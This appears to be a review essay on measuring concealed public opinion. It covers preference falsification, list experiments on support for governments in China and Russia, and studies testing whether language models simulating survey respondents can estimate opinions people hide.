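# Language models as a means of reading suppressed public opinion

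## Hidden opinion, and how surveys and language models estimate it

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of news, books, forum posts, official statements and other writing. Because models can answer questions in ordinary language, social scientists have begun to put survey questions to them as well as to people, and to treat the answers as estimates of what a population thinks. It is harder to use models to estimate opinions that people keep to themselves. Someone who fears the police, an employer or the neighbours may give an interviewer an answer they do not believe, which makes an ordinary poll less accurate. Some researchers expect a model to detect the concealed opinion from traces that people leave in their writing. Others expect it to repeat the polite or official answer, since that is what most of the text contains.

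The study of hidden opinion is much older than language models. It provides the basic concepts and the list experiment, a survey technique whose results are among the few that could be used to check a model's estimate. Much of the evidence comes from China, Russia and the United States, and a result from one country may not hold in another.

### Private and stated opinion

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) distinguished a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they convey to others. These correspond to private opinion, which is what someone thinks, whether or not they would say it, and stated opinion, which is what they say in public or to an interviewer. Kuran called it preference falsification when people state an opinion other than their own because of social or political pressure.

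Social pressure can make people hide their opinions even without a dictator. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran gave the examples of a gay person who stays in the closet and an intellectual who fears ridicule for approving of the wrong theory. Survey researchers use a related term, social desirability bias, for the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. It also covers milder cases, such as people who tell a pollster they voted when they hadn't.

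Kuran uses a small economic model to explain why people falsify their preferences. The government's position is 0, the opposition's is 1, and a person's private position, *x*, lies somewhere between them. Publicly backing either camp brings a reputational payoff from being a known supporter, which grows with the size of the camp, and a payoff from integrity, which shrinks the further the camp's position is from *x*. If the person expects a share *S* of society to back the opposition, then backing the government is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*) and backing the opposition is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*), where *f* and *F* are the reputational payoffs and *N* is the payoff from integrity. The person picks the larger sum.

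In the simplest version, where *N*(*z*) is *z*, a person publicly backs the government whenever *f* − *F* is greater than 2*x* − 1. Someone at *x* = 0.8, who clearly prefers the opposition, will still praise the government as long as the reputational advantage of doing so is above 0.6. Someone at *x* = 0.1 will praise it even if doing so somewhat hurts their reputation. A pollster hears the same answer from both and cannot tell how much of it comes from conviction and how much from the person's guess about everyone else. If the opposition begins to look larger, people like the first one start to publicly change sides, which can set off a cascade.

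Iran is Kuran's most detailed case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study judged the country an island of stability. The Soviet Union supported the Shah until the last few weeks. In May 1978 the Empress was still asking who Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, was. Khomeini said publicly that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in spring 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran's explanation is that a great many Iranians disliked the Shah but kept quiet about it while the opposition looked weak, so nobody could tell how many of them there were. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same explanation to Eastern Europe and adds that citizens who hid their views misled themselves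 as well as their rulers about the chances of an uprising.

Universal surprise is indirect evidence of a large hidden opposition, because it is also consistent with opinions having changed quickly in the final year. Telling the two apart would require a measurement of private opinion from before the event.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers use the list experiment to try to measure hidden opinion. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the control group see a few harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the treatment group do the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement.

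Suppose the control group endorses 2.0 items on average and the treatment group 2.6. Respondents were assigned to the lists at random, so both groups should agree with the harmless items equally often. The extra 0.6 must then come from the sensitive item, which means about 60% of people hold the sensitive view. If 80% say they hold that view when an interviewer asks them directly, the 20-point difference is the estimate of preference falsification.

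An answer of "three" does not reveal which items a respondent agrees with. But a respondent in the treatment group who agrees with every item, or with none, reveals their position on the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless items so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. Researchers must also assume that people answer truthfully when only their total is reported, and that adding the sensitive item does not change how they count the others.

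List experiments are also less precise than direct questions. With 1,000 people in each group, and individual counts that typically differ from the average by about one item, the margin of error on the estimate is roughly 9 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. A list experiment can therefore detect a large gap between stated and private opinion, but it is poor at detecting a small one and even worse at comparing small groups within the sample.

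### What the method found in China and Russia

When surveys ask Chinese citizens directly, they regularly find support for the Communist Party above 90%. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested that figure with two online surveys in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Their list experiments put support at between 50 and 70%, depending on the question. Support for Xi Jinping personally fell from about 95% under direct questioning to between 65 and 70% in the list experiments, a result that *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) also reports. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell from between 85 and 89% to just over half. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest cited fear of the consequences, but the list experiment suggested that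 fear held back nearly 40% of respondents. Carter, Carter and Schick treat even the lower support figures as upper bounds, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust list experiments either.

To find out whether Russians really backed the invasion of Ukraine that began in February 2022, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed about 3,000 of them online for *Solid support or secret dissent?*. They found that 71% supported the war when asked directly and 61% by the list method. An earlier sample, from 4 April 2022, had shown a wider gap, 68% against 53%. Chapkovski and Schaub report that the harmless items in that survey were cash payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion, and the sensitive one was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". Only 3% of the treatment group revealed their support for the sensitive item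 by endorsing all four.

The April sample also had a pattern that fear would produce. Among people who described themselves as reluctant to take risks, support was 66% when they were asked directly but 46% by the list method. Among those more willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. There is also some sign of conformity. In a follow-up survey, 87% of people who got most of their news from television backed the war when asked directly, but by the list method they were about as supportive as everyone else.

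All these respondents came from an online platform for paid tasks and were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general. The wording was also gentler than "invasion" would have been. With those reservations, the list estimates from both samples show a majority in favour of the war.

### How much of the gap is fear?

The best reason for doubting such gaps also comes from Russia. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports on list experiments that have measured support for Vladimir Putin since 2015. In January 2015, the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the group whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, close to the 86% who said directly that they supported him. By June 2022, support was 84% when people were asked directly but 63% by the list method, which makes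 it look as if Russians had grown more afraid.

But the team had also run the experiment with Fidel Castro in Putin's place, reasoning that Russians have no cause to lie about him. His support fell too, from 54% to 40%. In 2021 it had fallen from 56% to 34%. When the researchers replaced the politicians on the list with everyday statements about newspapers and income, Castro lost 31 points and Putin 29. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, meaning that people undercount as lists get longer, for reasons unrelated to fear. Anyone who reads the Putin gap as falsification would have to believe that Russians also hide their true feelings about Castro and the long-dead Leonid Brezhnev, but not about the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, for whom the list and direct figures nearly agreed in 2021. The team concludes that Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest,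 though they cannot rule out some falsification.

This raises doubts about the other studies. A 10-point gap on the Ukraine war is smaller than the gap for Castro. The 2020 Chinese lists used statements, the format in which the Russian team saw its largest errors. An error measured among Russians can't be applied directly to Chinese respondents, but it would be rash to treat a gap of nearly 30 points as entirely concealed dissent.

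Careless counting does not easily explain two findings. It should lower everyone's figures, so it is hard to see why it would do so mainly among people who dislike risk, as in the April 2022 sample. In the Chinese surveys, ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority when asked directly, but about 20 points less by the list method. Undercounting could produce that reversal only if minorities undercounted far more than the Han did, whereas fear easily explains it because minorities face more repression.

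Other list experiments in China vary widely in their results. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked about several institutions and compared their figures with those from an earlier study by Wenfang Tang. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, analysed a far larger national sample, using 12,156 of its respondents.

| Study | Respondents | Sensitive item | Asked directly | List estimate |
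|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | National, face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% |
| Li and colleagues | National, face to face, 2015 | Trust in county officials | 37.8% (separate survey, 2014) | 23.4% |

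Some of the spread comes from the way researchers asked. Carter, Carter and Schick object that Tang's list included items that others could check, and that interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen respondents count on their fingers, which undermines the concealment the list is meant to provide. The gap also depends on the subject. When Nicholson and Huang asked about the removal of the presidential term limit just after it happened, the gap was 22.6 points, far wider than for either level of government. They take this as a reason to believe the trust figures, because people who will admit doubts about the removal under cover of a list could have admitted distrust in the same way.

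The last row of the table compares two surveys with differently worded questions, so the size of its gap is only approximate and less useful than its pattern. In direct surveys, people with health insurance or a state pension reported more trust in county officials than others did, which looks like gratitude for welfare programmes. Li and colleagues found no such relationship in the list data. Falsification can therefore distort estimates of who supports a government as well as how many people do, and a model that learned from direct answers could reproduce both errors.

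Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex studied skipped questions rather than false answers. Using the World Values Survey, which covers about 100 countries, they measured how much more often people skip questions about their government, democracy and human rights than harmless questions, such as those about life satisfaction. If citizens of autocracies were afraid when answering, many should skip the sensitive questions. In most autocracies, the difference was small. It averaged 2.2 percentage points across autocracies, compared with 1.4 in full democracies. China was one of the exceptions, and Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime.

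However, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of candour, partly because the harshest governments do not allow the survey. Li and colleagues compared earlier work on China and noticed that richer and better-educated people seldom refuse a sensitive question but more often misreport, while poorer and less educated people do the reverse. Some people may refuse because they don't understand the question, and some of the most fluent answers may be false.

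*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a timed sorting test that counts quick pairing of "government" with pleasant words as implicit trust. It found that the Chinese public holds such trust, but that it was unrelated to the trust the same people reported. Carter, Carter and Schick reply that taking a test on a computer does not protect people from surveillance, and that a fast positive reaction might be a habit learned from fear. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, by Baik and Shen (2025), proposes using respondents' whole pattern of answers to sort them into true supporters, candid non-supporters and falsifiers.

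Jason Hickel notes in *Support for government in China* that list estimates of 62 to 77% are still about double the trust in government that Americans or the French report in ordinary surveys. Truex thinks that expressed support for the Party is almost certainly inflated and that the argument is over how much, which seems right. On present evidence, the inflation could be anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly thirty, and it varies with the question.

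### How a language model comes to answer a survey

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous collection of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the word that actually came next a higher probability. The result is a base model, which generates a likely continuation when given the opening of a document. The procedure doesn't check whether writers meant what they wrote. Sincerity makes a difference only where it helps prediction, as it might if complaints on an anonymous forum tend to continue differently from editorials in a party newspaper.

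After pretraining, developers post-train the base model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. They also shape what it declines to say. Familiar chat products use post-trained models, which may refuse to say whether a certain leader deserves support, or may set out both sides, whatever the pretraining text contained. This is a reason to prefer the base model for studying the opinions in the pretraining text, though many companies do not release theirs.

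Researchers can get survey answers from a language model in several ways. The simplest is to enter the question with its options and read the probability the model gives each one. If "agree" has a probability of 0.7, a researcher may report 70% agreement, assuming that the probability represents the share of people who agree. A persona prompt adds an instruction to answer as a person with given traits, such as a 58-year-old woman in rural Sichuan. Silicon sampling, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried on American surveys, uses persona prompts to simulate an entire sample. The researcher writes a prompt for each of perhaps 2,000 real respondents, giving their age, sex, region and other traits, then tallies the model's answers as a pollster would.

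A persona prompt of this kind specifies the speaker but not the listener. The woman in Sichuan might give her sister a different answer than she would give a stranger conducting a survey.

### Three things a model might estimate

A researcher who asks a model for "public opinion" could be asking for published, stated or private opinion. Published opinion is the balance of views in the text that people write and that editors and censors let through. It gives extra weight to people who write a lot and, in a country with state-run media, to the state. Stated opinion is what a representative sample would tell a pollster.

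Russia in 2022 shows how much poll answers, private opinion and the views in a model's training text can differ. Suppose a model estimates support for the war at 70%. That is almost exactly right as a forecast of the direct poll by Chapkovski and Schaub. As an estimate of private opinion, it is 9 points too high if their list experiment is right, but perhaps hardly wrong at all if the list experiment suffers from the undercounting that Frye and colleagues found. A second model, trained almost entirely on transcripts of state television, might estimate support at 95% and accurately reflect that text.

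Published, stated and private opinion each need a separate check. Researchers can check estimates of published opinion by counting the views in the text, and estimates of stated opinion by running a poll. For private opinion they have list experiments and a few rougher methods, whose errors may be as large as the gap they are trying to measure between stated and private opinion. On any subject where people hide what they think, a model that matches an ordinary poll has reproduced their stated opinion, but this is not evidence that it has estimated their private opinion.

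## The case that models can reveal unstated opinion

A poll records what someone tells one listener, usually a stranger who works for an institution. The same person may complain about food prices in a shop review, post under a pseudonym, pass on a joke about the president, or emigrate and write a memoir. Novelists let their characters say things they would not say themselves in an interview. Developers train language models on all of these kinds of text, so some researchers expect a model to reveal more about private opinion than a poll can.

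A modest version of the argument is that the hidden opinion appears somewhere in the model's training text, perhaps on an anonymous forum or in a newspaper published abroad, and the model learns it from there. A more ambitious version is that a model can infer an opinion even if nobody in the silent population has written it down. Suppose that, among people who can speak freely, those who grumble about prices and joke about officials also tend to oppose the government. A model that has learned this pattern could infer opposition among people who only grumble and joke. Most of the evidence for this kind of inference comes from research that was not about repression.

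### Searches and word associations

In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) used Google searches to study racial prejudice that Americans might hide from pollsters. He argued that people are franker with a search engine because they are online, probably alone and not taking part in an official survey. Americans included the word "porn" in more searches than "weather", but only about 20% of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, said they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Searches also track less embarrassing facts. A state's search rate for "God" accounts for 65% of the variation between states in belief in God, even though the top search of this kind is for the video game *God of War*.

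Stephens-Davidowitz measured prejudice by the share of an area's searches between 2004 and 2007 that included a racial slur against Black people. About a quarter of the searches with the slur also included the word "jokes". Barack Obama did better in 2008 than John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004, but not where people often searched for the slur. The American Prospect gives Stephens-Davidowitz's example of two local media markets, Denver and Wheeling, West Virginia. Kerry won about half the vote in both, and the national swing should have given Obama about 57% in each. Obama got 57% in Denver, which had the fourth-lowest rate of such searches in the country, and less than 48% in Wheeling, which had the seventh-highest. Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, which is 1.5 to 3 times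 as much as survey-based estimates.

The search measure and the General Social Survey broadly agreed about which states were most prejudiced, with a correlation of 0.6, but not about how prejudice related to party. In the survey, white respondents in more Democratic states were less likely to say that they would ban interracial marriage, but the search data showed no significant relationship between prejudice and the Democratic vote. Stephens-Davidowitz suggests that one reason is that prejudice is less acceptable among Democrats, who therefore under-report it more. If so, the searches picked up prejudice that the survey missed in the places where people had most reason to hide it.

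The New Republic's *Study* offers a more ordinary explanation for much of the voting pattern. Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia, where the searches were most common, since long before Obama ran, so the map would have looked similar for many liberal candidates. Stephens-Davidowitz has some evidence against this. Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives did not do significantly worse in high-search areas over the same period. In February 2008 polls on hypothetical contests against the Republican John McCain, white voters in high-search states were less willing to back Obama than Hillary Clinton. A general move away from Democrats is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

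The comparison with votes matters because the secret ballot is Kuran's standard for private preference. Few later studies have as good a check. But unlike searches, most of the text that models learn from was written for an audience. People who are frank when they search may be more careful in a forum post, even an anonymous one.

Research on word embeddings is closer to work on language models because it uses published text. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers that give its position in a space with many dimensions. A program learns these positions from the contexts in which writers use each word, so words with similar uses end up close together. The directions between words also carry information. For example, the direction from "England" to "London" is parallel to the direction from "France" to "Paris".

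Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured how much closer each occupation lay to words for women than to words for men. In an embedding trained on Google News, this measure accounted for 46% of the variation between occupations in women's share of the workforce, on a logarithmic scale. They then added online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each job with one sex. Once these ratings were included, the true workforce shares no longer made a significant difference. The embedding matched people's beliefs about jobs more closely than it matched who does them. The belief that nursing is women's work affects which words writers use around "nurse", so an embedding can reflect that belief even if no writer states it.

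The team also used embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century to estimate attitudes in periods with little survey data. The results agreed to a significant degree with the ratings they could be checked against, which people had given to 230 adjectives in 1977 and 1990. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a further test by Kurdi and colleagues on 600 billion words and word fragments of online text. A theory of stereotypes predicted that people would see warm groups as no more competent than others, or as less so. The embeddings showed the opposite, and so did implicit association tests, which rely on how fast people sort words. Text can therefore carry attitudes that people do not deliberately report. However, the online workers described these stereotypes when a researcher asked, so the stereotypes were not secret.

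### Simulated respondents and algorithmic fidelity

The embeddings that Garg and colleagues used give each word a single position, as if everyone used it in the same way. A language model bases its predictions on the preceding text, so it will continue "I am a liberal Democrat" differently from "I am a conservative Republican." Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) built silicon sampling on this property in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. In their view, a model like this has many political biases rather than one, each learned from the writing of a different group, and the right prompt will select one of them.

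They called the quality they were looking for algorithmic fidelity. It is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They proposed four criteria:

- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones, which Argyle and colleagues call a social science Turing test.
- Someone who sees only the answer can infer what kind of person the prompt described (backward continuity).
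- The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
- Ideas, traits and behaviour are related to one another in the answers as they are in human data (pattern correspondence).

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical threshold for its four criteria of algorithmic fidelity and instead calls for repeated support from different data. Any inference from stated to unstated opinion depends above all on one of these criteria, pattern correspondence, which requires the relationships among ideas, demographics and behavior in a model's output to match those in human data.

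To test the first two criteria, they used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. For each respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory giving traits such as age, sex, race, income and party, and had GPT-3 supply the words. They then showed human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people, who thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. These judges correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

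For the next test, which concerned votes, Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a major academic survey. Each backstory gave the person's race, sex, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing, and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. The 2012 and 2016 backstories also gave the person's state and feelings about the flag. Every backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name.

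People who write a lot online are not typical voters, so the team did not simply ask GPT-3 how Americans vote. They calculated

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*),

where *V* is a vote, *B* is a backstory and the sum runs over all the backstories. GPT-3 supplied P(*V* | *B*), the probability of the vote given the backstory. The survey sample supplied P(*B*), the share of the population that each backstory represents. This corrects for the groups that are over-represented online, provided that the model has the right probabilities within each group.

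| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Correlation between individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the 2020 votes from reports of the result. Its predictions were poor only for voters who leaned towards neither party. But the backstories included party and ideology, and it is easy to predict that a conservative Republican will vote Republican.

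In the last, broader test, the team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it produce the twelfth, repeating this for different questions. They used Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related. On average, the values for GPT-3 and the human respondents differed by only 0.026. Relationships that were weak in the survey were also weak in the model's answers, so GPT-3 was not just exaggerating party stereotypes.

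This is good evidence that a language model can learn how opinions correlate, at least in American politics. All the comparisons were with people's survey answers, which critics of silicon sampling take as a sign that the method only imitates those answers.

### Predicting opinion from the news people follow

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tried to predict opinion from what people read and watch. They used BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in missing words, partly because its original training text was limited to Wikipedia and books. They trained several copies further, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. In one, closing most businesses was ____ to deal with the outbreak,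 and the gap could be filled with "necessary" or "unnecessary".

The score for each answer was its probability in the copy trained on the news, divided by its probability in the original BERT. A score above 1 meant that training on the news had made the answer more likely. The researchers counted synonyms such as "required" toward an answer's probability, because a model may spread its prediction over several words that mean the same thing.

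They compared the scores with Pew Research Center surveys from March to June 2020 that had asked people for their main source of news. Across questions and audiences, the correlation between the score and the share of people choosing an answer was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without training on the news and 0.24 for a simpler word-sequence model trained on the same coverage. The predictions also fitted better for audiences who followed the pandemic closely, as expected if the news had influenced them.

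The method did much worse on consumer confidence, where the overall correlation was only 0.10. The correlation reached 0.38 for questions about changes in the country's economy, but it was negative for questions about changes in people's own finances, which they can judge without watching the news.

This result helps the case for models in one way, because the predictions came from text that the audiences had not written. A researcher could try the same method in a country where people are afraid to write but listen to foreign broadcasts. But news habits may predict stated opinion better than private opinion. Television viewers in Chapkovski and Schaub's Russian surveys stood out in their stated support for the war but not in the list experiment, so a model trained on Russian television might correctly predict what viewers say but be wrong about what they think. Chu and colleagues themselves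 describe public opinion as "only a window into privately held beliefs".

### Opinions that nobody had yet written down

GPT-3 and BERT are old models now, and supporters have since devised harder tests. The most striking, *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024), still used GPT-3 because its training text ended in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper prompted the model to answer questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns as liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. In 84% of cases, the answers reproduced the partisan differences that later surveys found.

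In 2019, someone could easily have predicted, wrongly, that conservatives would be more likely to call for lockdowns. Psychologists had linked conservatism to a fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. The researchers also asked GPT-3 to justify its answers and sorted more than 4,500 of the justifications by theme. Those for simulated liberals appealed more to safety and trust in scientists, and those for simulated conservatives more to freedom. GPT-3 had apparently learned enough about the two ideologies to apply them to a new issue. Kozlowski and colleagues propose using models this way to simulate people who can't be interviewed, including people in the past, but they warn that a model may reproduce a group's thinking inaccurately.

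This is the best evidence that a model can infer an opinion that nobody has stated. However, these opinions were unstated because the pandemic had not yet happened, not because Americans were afraid to state them. Americans had spent decades arguing openly about vaccines, guns and health care, and GPT-3 had learned from those arguments. People who keep quiet out of fear leave much less text for a model to learn from.

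Other researchers have tried to infer an individual's position on one subject from their positions on others. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used about 197,000 votes by 40,000 users of Debate.org, a largely American debating site. They trained a language model to place two statements close together if the same people tended to agree with both. A person's position was the average of their statements. For a new debate, the researchers predicted that the person would choose "I agree" or "I disagree", whichever was nearer to the person's position.

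The predictions were right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more popular side. Accuracy depended heavily on how much nearer one answer was than the other. The method did no better than chance when the two were equally distant, but people nearly always chose the nearer answer when the other was about two and a half times as far away. Predictions were also better for users with longer voting records, and better for debates about religion than for debates about sport.

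*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small, freely available models on data from the same site without training them for the task. The score gave equal weight to "agree" and "disagree", so random guessing would get about 50%. The models averaged 50.5% when given no information about the person, 56.0% when given the person's background, 56.5% when given some of their other beliefs and 57.8% when given both. The best model reached 63.5%. Background helped most with politics and religion, but it included the political and religious labels users had chosen for themselves.

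*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in Mandarin on survey data from Taiwan. Each model received a person's background, their answers to 28 questions from an election survey, and the overall distribution of answers to 14 other questions, then predicted the person's answers to those 14. The best model was exactly right 52% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 47% of the time, and a statistical model that used only background did no better. Most of the useful information was in the person's other opinions, as it must be if models are to infer unstated opinions from stated ones. A different statistical model, trained on the full answers of about 960 other respondents, reached 58%.

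Richer information about each person seems to help. According to Ku and colleagues, Park and colleagues gave a model two-hour interviews with each person and predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them when asked again later. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) studied real social media users rather than simulated ones. They had a language model read the users' posts before the 2020 US election and record each person's likely background and vote, then weighted the results to match the population. This measures what people chose to tell their followers, which may be franker than what they would tell a pollster.

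The gains in predicting individuals' opinions are mostly modest, but an estimate of a whole country's opinion can be accurate despite many individual mistakes. If a model wrongly counts 20 supporters of a government as opponents and 20 opponents as supporters, the totals are still right. Fear pushes the mistakes in one direction, so they don't cancel out.

### A worked example

Suppose that half the people in a country complain about prices and that complaining about prices is safe. Nobody there will say whether they oppose the government. A model has learned from text by people who write freely, in which 80% of those who complain about prices oppose their government, as do 30% of those who don't. The estimate for the silent country is

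0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

This is the calculation Argyle and colleagues used for votes, but with a complaint instead of a backstory. It produces an estimate of opposition even though no one in the country has expressed any.

Now suppose that the true figures in the silent country are 60% and 20%. One possible reason is that complaining about prices is among the few complaints the authorities allow, so that loyal citizens do it too. The right answer is then

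0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

The model estimates a majority where there is actually a minority. Its 15-point error is larger than the 9-point margin of error of a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group, and no one could detect it from the model's output. Simulating more people would not reduce the error, because every simulated person would have the same wrong probabilities.

An error in the number of complainers distorts the estimate less than an error in the links. If only 40% complain in writing, because some people are nervous even about prices, the first calculation gives 50% instead of 55%. Missing 10 points of complaint lowers the estimate by 5 points, which is 10% of the 50-point difference between complainers and everyone else. When the links are wrong, the estimate is off by their full average error.

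Changes over time may be easier to estimate than levels. If the share of complainers rises from 50% to 70%, the model's estimate rises from 55% to 65%, while true opposition rises from 40% to 48%. The model gets the direction right but overstates the increase. Its estimates could still help show whether discontent is growing, but only if the links between complaining and opposition stay the same. A crackdown that frightened opponents out of complaining about prices would lower the estimate even if opposition had not changed.

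### What the argument needs

A model can reveal a hidden opinion only if that opinion, or something related to it, leaves traces in the training text. These traces can be indirect, as with the words writers use around "nurse", but a model cannot learn from conversations nobody wrote down. Anonymous forums and writing from abroad help, although emigrants and people who post about politics may differ from those who stay and keep quiet. Censors may also remove much of the other writing.

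The links between opinions also have to carry over from people who speak freely to people who don't. Argyle and colleagues, Kozlowski and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all studied Americans, and Taiwan is also a democracy, so none of these studies tests this. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider simulation a promising research method, but accept in *Position* that its results have been limited so far. They list five challenges that they believe researchers can overcome, including making models work in situations unlike their training data. Models can get the links wrong even when they simulate a survey that people answer openly. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated Singaporeans with GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, and found moderately accurate averages but too little variety and distorted relationships between opinions. An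 estimate that depends on those relationships could be wrong even when the averages look accurate.

Finally, the researcher has to question the model in a way that brings the opinion out. Reading off the probability the model assigns to each answer is the simplest method but may not be a good one. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meister and colleagues found these probabilities rather unlike the spread of human answers. They got closer to the human spread by asking a model to simulate 30 people or to describe the likely distribution in words.

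The choice of model also matters. Kozlowski and colleagues preferred the original GPT-3 because it was a base model. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models with and without post-training to show how much the choice affects simulated attitudes. In a survey from Taiwan, post-trained models did worst on the most sensitive question, whether the island should move towards independence or unification with China. On average they predicted a person's exact position on an 11-point scale 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the statistical model trained on other respondents. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language models hedge. If so, the person's other answers contained useful information that the models failed to use.

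A researcher could also ask the model for a diary entry instead of a reply to an interviewer. But it is hard to tell which prompt elicits unstated opinion, because the one whose results best match a survey may only be the best at reproducing stated opinion.

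## The case that models only imitate survey answers

Sceptics of silicon sampling argue that models do badly even at predicting what people say freely, which should be easier than inferring what frightened people think. When a model gets a familiar poll question right, they suspect that it learned the result from reports of earlier polls, or that it is applying a stereotype of the group or country named in the prompt. Either could produce a believable figure on a much-discussed subject in an open society, but would be little help with an opinion that no pollster has managed to measure.

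The sceptics mostly test models on questions that people can answer without fear, about topics such as elections, trust in the police and satisfaction with life. Almost any method predicts some of these answers correctly, so several of the tests compare the model with a simple rule, such as giving every group the national average.

### Forecasting an election before it happened

Most tests of silicon sampling use surveys or elections whose results were public before developers trained the model. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by using forecasts that the company finalized five weeks before the vote in 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

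For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed table of the electorate, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and national figures on party identification in 2026. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day and with preliminary election returns.

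| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The polls picked only one more winner than the simulation, and fourteen races is a small sample. Much of the simulation's error came from a lean in the same direction across races. Without that lean, the typical error would have been about 6 points for the simulated voters and 5 for the polls, though nobody could have known how much to correct before the election.

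The simulation usually matched the direction of demographic differences in a CNN poll of voters but understated their size. It did worst with young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These people lack the firm party loyalty that would let a model easily predict their vote.

A Senate election is also a secret ballot, so this test compares the model with what people did in private. Few tests of silicon sampling do this. But American voters seldom have to hide their choice from the authorities, so the result is weak evidence about places where people do.

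The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated respondents on survey questions in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the same project, reports that they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

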